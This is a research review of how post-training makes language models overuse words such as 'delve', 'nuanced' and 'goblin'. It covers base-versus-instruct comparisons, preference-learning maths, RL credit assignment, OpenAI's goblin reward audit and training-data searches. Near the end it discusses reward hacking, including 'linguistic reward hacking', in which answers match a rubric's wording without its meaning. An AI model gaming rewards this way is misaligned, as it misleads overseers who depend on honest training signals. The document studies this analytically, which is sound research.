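The simplest comparison is to give both models the same prompts and count the words in their output. Juzek and Ward did this in their 2025 study with the base version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and Instruct, the assistant Meta built from it. They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced them, and kept the 9,853 that had at least 40 words. They cut each abstract in half and asked both models to continue the first part. Base models continue text anyway, so the task was nearly the same for both. They then used GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is", which left about 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct.

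A tagging program reduced each word to its dictionary form and labelled its part of speech, so "delves" and "delve" counted as one word, and the noun "run" counted separately from the verb. Juzek and Ward then used a chi-squared test to find the words whose rates differed between the two collections.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
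| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |

The ratios are less precise than they look because most of the words at the top of the list occurred only about once in the base model's text, which is a rate of 0.6 per million. If the base model had written "nuanced" one more time, the word's ratio would have halved. The increase is not in doubt, though, since Instruct wrote the word about a hundred times.

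"Radar" is a false hit. Some of the sampled abstracts were about radar, and both models had the same prompts, but Instruct stayed on the subject in its continuations and the base model did not, so Instruct had more reason to use the word. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is also near the top of the list, probably for the same reason.

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts, so post-training was not just correcting a base model that used them too rarely. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as overused by models, 28 were more common in Instruct's text than in the base model's. But these counts don't show whether Instruct prefers a word or more often makes points that call for it. It may write "nuanced" more often, for example, because it more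 often describes a question as complicated.

### Scoring the same text with both models

Once two models start writing, their texts diverge, and each later word has a different context. A tighter method fixes the text and asks both models how probable a word is at each position. For a word w at position t, the change is

Δ(w, t) = log p_after(w | text before t) − log p_before(w | text before t)

where "before" is the base model and "after" is the post-trained one. With natural logarithms, a value of 0 means no change and a value of 2.3 means that the word has become ten times as probable. The word doesn't have to be the one in the text. A researcher can ask how probable "crucial" was at the point where a scientist wrote "important". If a word spans several tokens, their log probabilities are added together.

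Subtracting the change for a synonym v gives a measure of word choice. The sum that turns scores into probabilities is the same for every word at a given position, so it cancels and leaves only the scores, z:

Δ(w, t) − Δ(v, t) = [z_after(w) − z_after(v)] − [z_before(w) − z_before(v)]

If this value is positive where the text calls for the idea, post-training has shifted the choice from v towards w. Both models are given the same preceding text, so the need for the idea is the same.

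A second check is to measure Δ at positions that don't call for the idea. If post-training raised the score of "load-bearing" in every context, Δ should be about as large in a sentence about breakfast as in one about a program that depends on a single file. If post-training instead strengthened the connection between the idea of dependence and the word, Δ should be large in the sentence about the program and close to zero in the one about breakfast.

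Scoring a fixed text misses the effect of the model's own writing on what comes next. If "crucial" becomes 4 times as probable at fixed positions but 12 times as frequent in free writing, the remaining factor of 3 must come from the text the assistant writes around it. The assistant may make more claims of importance, or it may repeat words it has already used. Running both tests therefore shows roughly how much of the increase comes from word choice and how much from the surrounding text.

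Researchers usually compare the two models on text that the trained model wrote. *The Imitation Game* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, finds where the base model ranks the trained model's most probable token at each position. A token is "unshifted" if the base model also ranks it first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. In one comparison, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises an earlier finding that base and instruction-following models mostly agree, and differ mainly on stylistic tokens such as discourse markers. Ranking can understate overuse, because a synonym that moves from second place to first counts only as marginal, even though a model that always picks the top token would start writing it every time.

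*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the two models' entire probability distributions at each position, rather than ranks, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This picks up smaller changes, but a single number per position doesn't identify which word became more likely.

Juzek and Ward used a coarser form of the method in their 2024 study of "delve" and ChatGPT's other overused words. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 the same 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them, and calculated the average entropy per word, which they treated as a measure of surprise. The base model scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, while the chat model scored 1.051 and 0.886. Only the chat model, which had been through post-training, scored lower on ChatGPT's versions. The scores cover whole abstracts, so Juzek and Ward could not attribute the difference to the 21 words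 they were studying.

Their measure also captures surprise imperfectly, because the published formula weights each log probability by the probability itself. A word to which the model gives a probability near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the score. The chat model scored lower than the base model on human abstracts, although other research has found it considerably worse at predicting human text. Its low scores may partly reflect greater confidence in general. Comparing the two sets of abstracts within each model is more informative than comparing the models with each other.

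### Finding the contexts where two models differ

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for differences between two models without choosing words in advance. They took about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers. For each word, they recorded its probability under both models, along with 768 numbers from a third model that describe the word in its context. Another network then sorted these records into groups with similar contexts and similar gaps in probability. The researchers kept a group only if the median gap exceeded 0.1, or if one model typically gave the word more than 2.7 times the other's probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded descriptions that didn't fit.

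Post-training made the models worse at predicting this human text overall, but it made particular expressions more probable in particular contexts. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 9.9 to 13.9 between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. It rose from 9.8 to 12.8 between the base and preference-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. The chat version of Llama still did better than its base model in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two. These included exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". The preference-trained OLMo was better than its base model at predicting phrases such as "have a word with".

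Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether such differences appear in free writing, using Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B. They used the groups to predict which model would write each of eight strings more often. Six of the predictions held with statistical significance across 500 texts from each model. They did not repeat the test with a base model and the assistant trained from it.

BehaviorBox can miss overused words because it scores only the words in the original text. If "delve" becomes more probable where the text has "examine", BehaviorBox can detect only a drop in the probability of "examine". A researcher who already suspects a word should therefore measure its probability directly at such positions.

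### Whether human preferences add the words

Juzek and Ward attribute the change between Llama's base and Instruct versions mainly to preference learning. The two versions also differ in their training on example answers, tool use and safety, but they knew of no evidence that any of these produces overused words. In their 2024 study, they found no support for the original training text or the model's design as causes, although they still suspected both had some influence. They also tested whether "delve" comes from the English of the workers who rate answers, for instance in Nigeria. In the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most varieties, the 21 words were not especially common in any one variety.

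Preference learning can add a word only if the people or models doing the rating favour text that contains it. In the 2024 study, 201 people in India compared pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In the 607 ratings that passed the checks, raters slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. Half the pairs had a version with "delve" in its first sentence, and raters disliked those versions in particular. Juzek and Ward recognised that the design was flawed because ChatGPT had to use words such as "surpasses" even when nothing in the abstract surpassed anything, so raters were partly judging words the text didn't need.

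In the 2025 experiment, the words arose naturally in generated abstracts. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward removed any that contained one of the 21 well-known words or fell outside 90 to 110 words, which left 8,710. They scored each abstract by adding up how much the frequency of its words had increased between the base model and Instruct, in thousands of per cent. They then paired abstracts written from the same keywords and selected the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The higher-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7, with almost identical lengths.

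They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% in Africa, because companies often hire raters there. After removing people who failed attention checks, finished too few items or answered too quickly, they had 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. Raters chose the richer version 52.4% of the time. A chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.01. However, that test treats every rating as independent, and here each person rated up to 20 pairs and every pair had many ratings.

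Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It produced the same 52.4%, but the significance test they report for it compares that share with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%, which would mean no preference. The reported z-value of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5% and includes 50%. The evidence for a general preference is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

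The result also reversed for "nuanced", the word that had increased most. Raters chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, as people did with "delve". Meta's raters, who worked earlier, may not have made that association. Juzek and Ward noticed this split only after collecting the data, and they call for more data before drawing a conclusion.

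The paired abstracts share keywords but may differ in their claims or sentence structure, so raters may have responded to something else that accompanies the overused words. Training could amplify a real preference for these words, but only a comparison of checkpoints from before and after the preference stage could show that preference learning added them to Llama.

### Which stage adds the habit

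Some open model families include a checkpoint for every stage of post-training. *The One-Word Census* used three of these families to study a simple kind of word choice. It asked each checkpoint to name something in one word, such as a tree or a tool, 20 times for each of 96 categories. It calculated how often the checkpoint gave the answer most common among 105 other models.

| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning |
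|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Training on example answers produced the largest change in all three families. Part of that change came from learning to answer the question, so the census also compared the probabilities that each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after training on examples, but the top answer's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%. The preference mostly existed in the base model, and training on examples made the model produce the preferred answers more consistently.

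A model can also start to favour a word that isn't common in the training examples. Olmo 3.1 32B began to choose "serendipity" after this stage, though the word appears in only 395 of the stage's 2.15 million examples. The two smaller models never chose it at any stage in 50 attempts each.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, measured how often longer answers used the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, or "not X, but Y". They collected 12,518 answers from 12 checkpoints in five open model families. In all five, the construction became more common after training on example answers. Its frequency rose again after preference learning in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families that provide a checkpoint for that stage. In both families' preference data, the chosen answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones, by a relative 14.7% in Tülu 3 and 26.5%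 in OLMo 2. Peng and colleagues describe this evidence as observational and say that only controlled retraining could show which stage or data caused the rise.

Most of the open models also didn't overuse the construction. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 times in the human comparison text and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in five commercial models. The open checkpoints show that both stages can increase a habit, but they don't explain why it became so much stronger in the commercial models.

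Peng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label whether each use was needed, meaning that the context had raised the rejected idea and rejecting it added something. It labelled 45.9% of 307 uses by the commercial models as needed, compared with 63.6% of 33 human uses. If those proportions hold generally, the commercial models still made needed corrections at about two to seven times the human rate. The excess would then arise partly because the models had more occasions for a correction and partly because they made more unneeded ones. Labelling each checkpoint's answers in the same way would show whether each training stage adds needed corrections, unneeded ones or both.

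Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because it usually comes last, after the other stages have changed the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, six of which, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If a word becomes more common in an RL-Zero model, the cause can't be example answers or preference data from post-training. The Instruct branch is harder to interpret because its training on examples began from a reasoning model that had already learned from other examples. Its own data also included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so a word that appears at that stage may have come from OpenAI's models.

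Post-training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and Instruct used none in 9,241. The sample is tiny, and if both models used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training doesn't make models' style less human, but its test could easily miss a large change in a single word. The study measured how often 24 features, including headers, semicolons and "delve into", appeared in 1,000 texts from each model, and compared each rate with the rate in a large text collection. None of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models differed significantly on average, with every p-value above 0.25. This is weak evidence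 that the models were alike, because the ratios varied so much between features, with those for headers far higher than the rest. The instruction-tuned version had the higher average in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo-1B the average rose from 8 times the comparison rate to 105 times.

### Base models as a baseline

Base models may not follow instructions, so a comparison can change the task along with the training. Asked for an essay about bridges, a base model might produce a list of essay titles. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of how models use analogies, found that the base versions of Gemma-2 could not follow its requests. The base versions of Qwen-2.5 could, so comparing them with the instruction-tuned versions was more meaningful. But base models that follow instructions have probably learned from text resembling assistant data, so they are less useful for showing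 what training on ordinary text alone produces.

Genre can also differ between the models. Mahapatra suggests that people mostly ask assistants for explanations, which contain more headers and formal phrases than a general text collection does. An assistant could then use a formal word more often than its base model because it writes more formal text, even if both models choose the word at the same rate within that genre. Juzek and Ward limit this effect by having both models continue half-written scientific abstracts.

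Newer base models have another weakness as a baseline because the web now contains a lot of model-written text. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. In a sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. False alarms account for little of this, since the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021 samples. Pew cautions that pages with a detectable date are not a random subset of the web.

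Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, including "delve", "crucial" and "underscore", in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their combined rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026, with most of the increase occurring by early 2024. The first figure covers only pages that were a few months old at most, so a change in the kinds of pages sampled may explain some of the increase.

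A base model trained on model-written pages can pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins. Suppose people use a word once per million words and an assistant uses it 50 times. A base model trained only on human text would also use it about once, so the comparison would show a 50-fold increase. If model-written pages had raised the base model's rate to 10, the increase would be only fivefold. Much of the habit would then seem to come from ordinary text, although it came from the post-training of earlier models.

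The evidence that base models have already picked up habits from text written by earlier language models is mixed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last in its comparison without such text in its training data. Davinci-002 was among the closest to human style, but the base version of Llama 3.1 was closer, so training on newer web text had evidently not made Llama write like an assistant in general. Yet of the 13 models for which Mahapatra reports rates for "delve into", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used it most, at 178 times the rate in the comparison text. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so its training text could have included pages written with ChatGPT. Prompts that called for explanatory writing could also have contributed. Comparing a base model with human text from before November 2022 shows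 whether the model already overuses the word, but it doesn't show the cause.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the most widely used assistants, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models. Findings from Llama and Olmo apply to those assistants only by analogy. Wu, Li and colleagues' October 2026 review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, describes the mechanism behind overused words as unsettled and comparable measurements of the newest models as scarce.

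Comparing two assistants built from the same base model is a partial substitute. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base, but *The One-Word Census* found that their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Later training must have caused those differences, though the comparison can't show what either model inherited from the base.

Even an ideal comparison measures only how often a word appears, and a word that is rare before post-training may still name a concept the base model had. *From Geometry to Behavior* looked for an internal direction associated with analogies in seven pairs of models and found one in every base model, including those that could not explain something by analogy when asked.

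## Tracing a word to rewards and training data

Comparing checkpoints can show that a word became more common during one stage of training, but not what in that stage caused the increase. To find the cause, researchers can audit the rewards or search the training data for text the model could have learned the word from. For most commercial models, only the developer can do either.

### How a slight preference becomes heavy overuse

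In preference learning, developers usually want the model to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they started from. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes a text y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them.

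*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that maximise this expression. They must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each text to zero:

R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For any two texts a and b, the constant of proportionality cancels:

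π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the difference between their rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and two texts with equal rewards keep their original ratio however small β is. So if a model already overuses a word after training on example answers, a reward that is indifferent to the word won't correct the habit.

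Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−Δr)), so the reward gap Δr is the logarithm of the odds of choosing a. In Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment, raters chose the abstract richer in overused words 52.4% of the time, which gives a gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training then multiplies the odds of such text by about 2.6 if β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, and by about 120 if β is 0.02. If such texts made up 1% of the starting model's output, their share would rise to about 2.6% in the first case and 55% in the second.

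The experiment's 95% confidence interval, about 49.3% to 55.5%, is too wide to give a precise estimate. With β at 0.1, the odds could fall by as much as a quarter or rise as much as ninefold. With β at 0.02, they could rise by a factor of up to about 60,000. The calculation shows that a preference too slight to notice could cause heavy overuse, but it doesn't show that this preference did.

The formula also applies to whole texts rather than single words. The richer abstracts contained many overused words and may have differed in other ways, so the gap of 0.096 includes the effect of all those differences. If ten words contributed equally and nothing else mattered, each would add 0.0096 to the reward. Training would then multiply the odds of including any one of them by 1.1 if β is 0.1 and by 1.6 if β is 0.02.

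Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution either, because a network can't adjust the probability of each text separately. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that can't reach the optimum tends to concentrate on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outputs to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. Actual overuse could therefore be greater or smaller than the formula predicts.

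Raters may also prefer a text just because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this on HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers, using 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Adding α log π₀(y) to the reward raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, so a text that was twice as probable as an equally good alternative becomes about 100 times as probable.

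That figure is probably far too high. The study fitted α to log probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. If the fitted values were averages over each answer, the power for a 200-token answer would be only about 1.03. Familiarity also strengthens only what the starting model already tends to write. It could explain why a model settles on one of several common synonyms, but it doesn't explain "nuanced" well, because the base version of Llama hardly ever used that word.

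### Credit for words that did nothing

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can make a word more common even if nobody prefers it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the method that DeepSeek used to train R1. The method gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for its group of attempts at the same problem. Mishra et al. prove that if the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is filler.

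Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each token gets an advantage of +0.75 in a successful attempt and −0.25 in a failed one. Suppose also that one of the eight attempts contains "load-bearing" and that the word has no effect on success. The word has a one in four chance of being in a successful attempt, so its average advantage is zero, but in any one group its advantage is either +0.75 or −0.25. Over 100 such groups, the total is typically about 4 above or below zero. A total of +4 is more than the word would get from five successes and no failures.

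A penalty for diverging from the starting model would pull the word's frequency back toward its original level after such a run of luck, but Mishra and colleagues leave that penalty out of their analysis. They explain how a spandrel can arise, but not how often one survives in practice.

A word that is more common in successful attempts won't necessarily spread. A model might write "load-bearing" mostly after it has understood how a program works, which is also when it tends to succeed. Training reinforces the word in those attempts, but it equally reinforces "essential" in attempts where the model understood the program just as well and chose that word instead. With enough samples, the two effects cancel, because the choice of word made no difference to success. An audit that finds higher rewards for outputs containing a word must therefore also check what else those outputs had in common.

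Chance has more effect on which words training reinforces when answers are long. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the update for each token into a part due to that token and a part due to all the others. In a long answer, the second part can vary far more than the first, so whether training reinforces a minor word depends mostly on the rest of the answer.

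The training algorithm may also make already common words more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training with correct ones. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this limit allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already probable. If that is the cause, training could reinforce words a model already uses often, even if nothing rewards them.

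Researchers dispute the explanation. Llama and OLMo 2 gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen may also have seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. All these experiments concern mathematical accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about vocabulary.

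Equal credit also makes it harder to train a word out of a model. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that a penalty for one error is spread over the whole response, where credit from other rewards can outweigh it. The paper proposes estimating which tokens each reward depends on and directing the credit to those tokens.

Such methods could also help with audits. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a reward model's own gradients to weight each word. In an answer about the legacy of the "Greek Empire", the word "accurately" received a very high weight. It introduced a useful correction of the name to "Ancient Greece", so the weight alone can't show whether the reward model rewards the word or the correction.

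### OpenAI's goblin investigation

The best-documented reward audit of an overused word is OpenAI's investigation of "goblin", published on 29 April 2026. It began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming until the words became even more common in GPT-5.4.

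A second analysis looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

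OpenAI reasoned that a general trend on the internet would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the instructions asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI next compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. This ruled out differences in subject. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

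OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the creature words scoring higher in 16. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of datasets. The size of the difference matters even more, because Δr/β determines how much training can amplify the words' use.

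OpenAI then tested whether the habit had spread beyond the personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. This shows that the habit spread, but not whether it was tied to a meaning. Training could have raised the word's score regardless of context. It could also have strengthened the connection between the idea of hidden mischief and the word "goblin", which would have the same effect if that idea came up as often as before in both kinds of answer.

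A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". This suggested a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain "goblin", and the word becomes more common in the model's attempts. If developers then use those attempts as example answers, the next round of training starts from a higher rate. In the idealised formula, each round starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the increases in the word's odds multiply. Three rounds that each raised the odds by a factor of 2.6 would raise them about 18-fold.

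OpenAI also found other overused creature words, such as "pigeon", but judged most uses of "frog" legitimate. Word counts alone could not have shown this difference. A person or a model had to judge whether each answer had a reason to mention the animal. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made these judgements or how many uses it examined.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the words less. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

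OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt for Codex that banned mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, and Gizmodo reports that it appeared twice in the prompt.

### What the goblin audit leaves open

The audit gives good evidence that a reward favoured outputs mentioning goblins and that the overuse spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. To measure how much of the overuse the reward caused, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without that reward. This would take several runs, because chance can also change how often a model uses a word. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

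The fall in March does not show that the reward caused the overuse. Retiring the personality removed the instructions behind two-thirds of the mentions, so the count would probably have fallen even if the reward had no effect. The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the habit persisting through training data, but GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in many other ways.

The habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing creatures in ChatGPT's answers for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started before November. The investigation doesn't include the date when the Nerdy reward came into use. The reward may have amplified a preference the model already had, which would also help to explain why the habit involved goblins rather than other creatures.

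It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word itself or the style that came with it. An output that mentions a goblin probably contains a joke or a metaphor, and the reward was meant to encourage both. Comparing outputs for the same task doesn't remove this difference in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, between answers edited to differ in one trait, such as flattery. It also measures how strongly the trait predicts human choices and how strongly it predicts the reward model's choices. Comparing the two can show whether the reward model has exaggerated a slight human bias.

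To test "goblin", a researcher could take the phrase "a little goblin in the timing code" and write one version with "imp" and another with "intermittent fault". If the reward is the same for "goblin" and "imp" but lower for "intermittent fault", it favours a playful image. Training on that reward should then leave the ratio of "goblin" to "imp" as it was in the starting model, apart from chance. If "goblin" scores higher than "imp", the reward favours the word itself or something about goblins in particular.

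A reward for playful metaphor partly rewards meaning, because it encourages the model to describe a fault as small, hidden and mischievous. The model then has more occasions to express that idea, so semantic need and the choice rate can rise together. Users who chose the Nerdy personality may want such descriptions, but other users did not ask for them.

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for creature words in its GPT-6 models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the agency Graphite, reports other habits of GPT-6 Astra. The model uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do, but it describes things by negation 12 times as often.

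### Searching the training data

Researchers can search the training data of an open model for the source of a word. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, did this for names and settings that recur in models' stories. They gave five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse.

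Names are useful for this kind of test because a story's meaning rarely depends on which name it uses. A character called "Elias" could usually be called "Thomas" instead, so heavy use of "Elias" is almost entirely a preference for that name. "Lighthouse" is less clear-cut, since a writer might want a setting that suggests solitude.

Hamilton and Mimno compared the models' stories with 2,700 published novels and with the training data of OLMo 3, the only model in the study whose training data is public. They trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text in that data.

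| Word | Models' stories, per million words | Published novels | Web fiction in base training | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

All three words were most common in the post-training stories, but were still far rarer there than in the models' own stories. About 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.8%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Simply imitating the average post-training story would not produce the models' rate of 88.3%.

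The amplification formula shows how large a preference could explain the increase from 3.8% to 88.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 190. With β at 0.1, that requires a reward difference of about 0.53, equivalent to raters choosing stories with these words 63% of the time. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and towards the safest stories. They leave this idea to future work. If it is right, training would reward a kind of story, and the names would become more common because they appear in it.

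The comparison may also mix different kinds of requests. Many post-training stories were fan fiction about existing characters, where "Elias" would be the wrong name. If the few examples that answer a bare request for a story often feature a lighthouse, imitation could explain more than the overall average suggests. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair. Preference learning depends on the difference between accepted and rejected answers, so the 8.0% figure doesn't show whether that stage favoured the words.

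*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates the result when it describes the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno found stories that OLMo 3 could have learned the words from, but they did not retrain it without those stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared from its output.

Longer expressions are easier to trace than single words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds passages in an Olmo model's training data that match the model's output word for word. In one story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. A single word such as "crucial" would match too many documents for this to be useful. Even for a longer phrase, a match shows only that the model could have learned it from that passage.

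### "Genuinely" and Claude's constitution

Some users have suggested that Claude overuses "genuinely" because of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Anthropic writes there that it wants Claude to be "genuinely helpful", and one reader counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in the document. Anthropic's announcement describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

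The proposed mechanism is a reward for agreeing with the constitution. If another model grades Claude's answers against the constitution, it might give slightly higher scores to answers that sound like that document. Training could then amplify this preference, as it might amplify a human grader's. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the general problem linguistic reward hacking, in which an answer satisfies the wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. Adding "genuinely" to a sentence would be a mild example, since the word signals sincerity without making the answer more sincere.

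Anthropic has not published the scores that would test this, and there are other explanations. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training on model-written documents about the constitution, so Claude could have learned the word by imitation. An earlier Claude that already overused the word could also have introduced it to the constitution while helping to write it. Or a model trained to care about honesty may have more reason to use the word, because it more often distinguishes what is real from what only appears to be.

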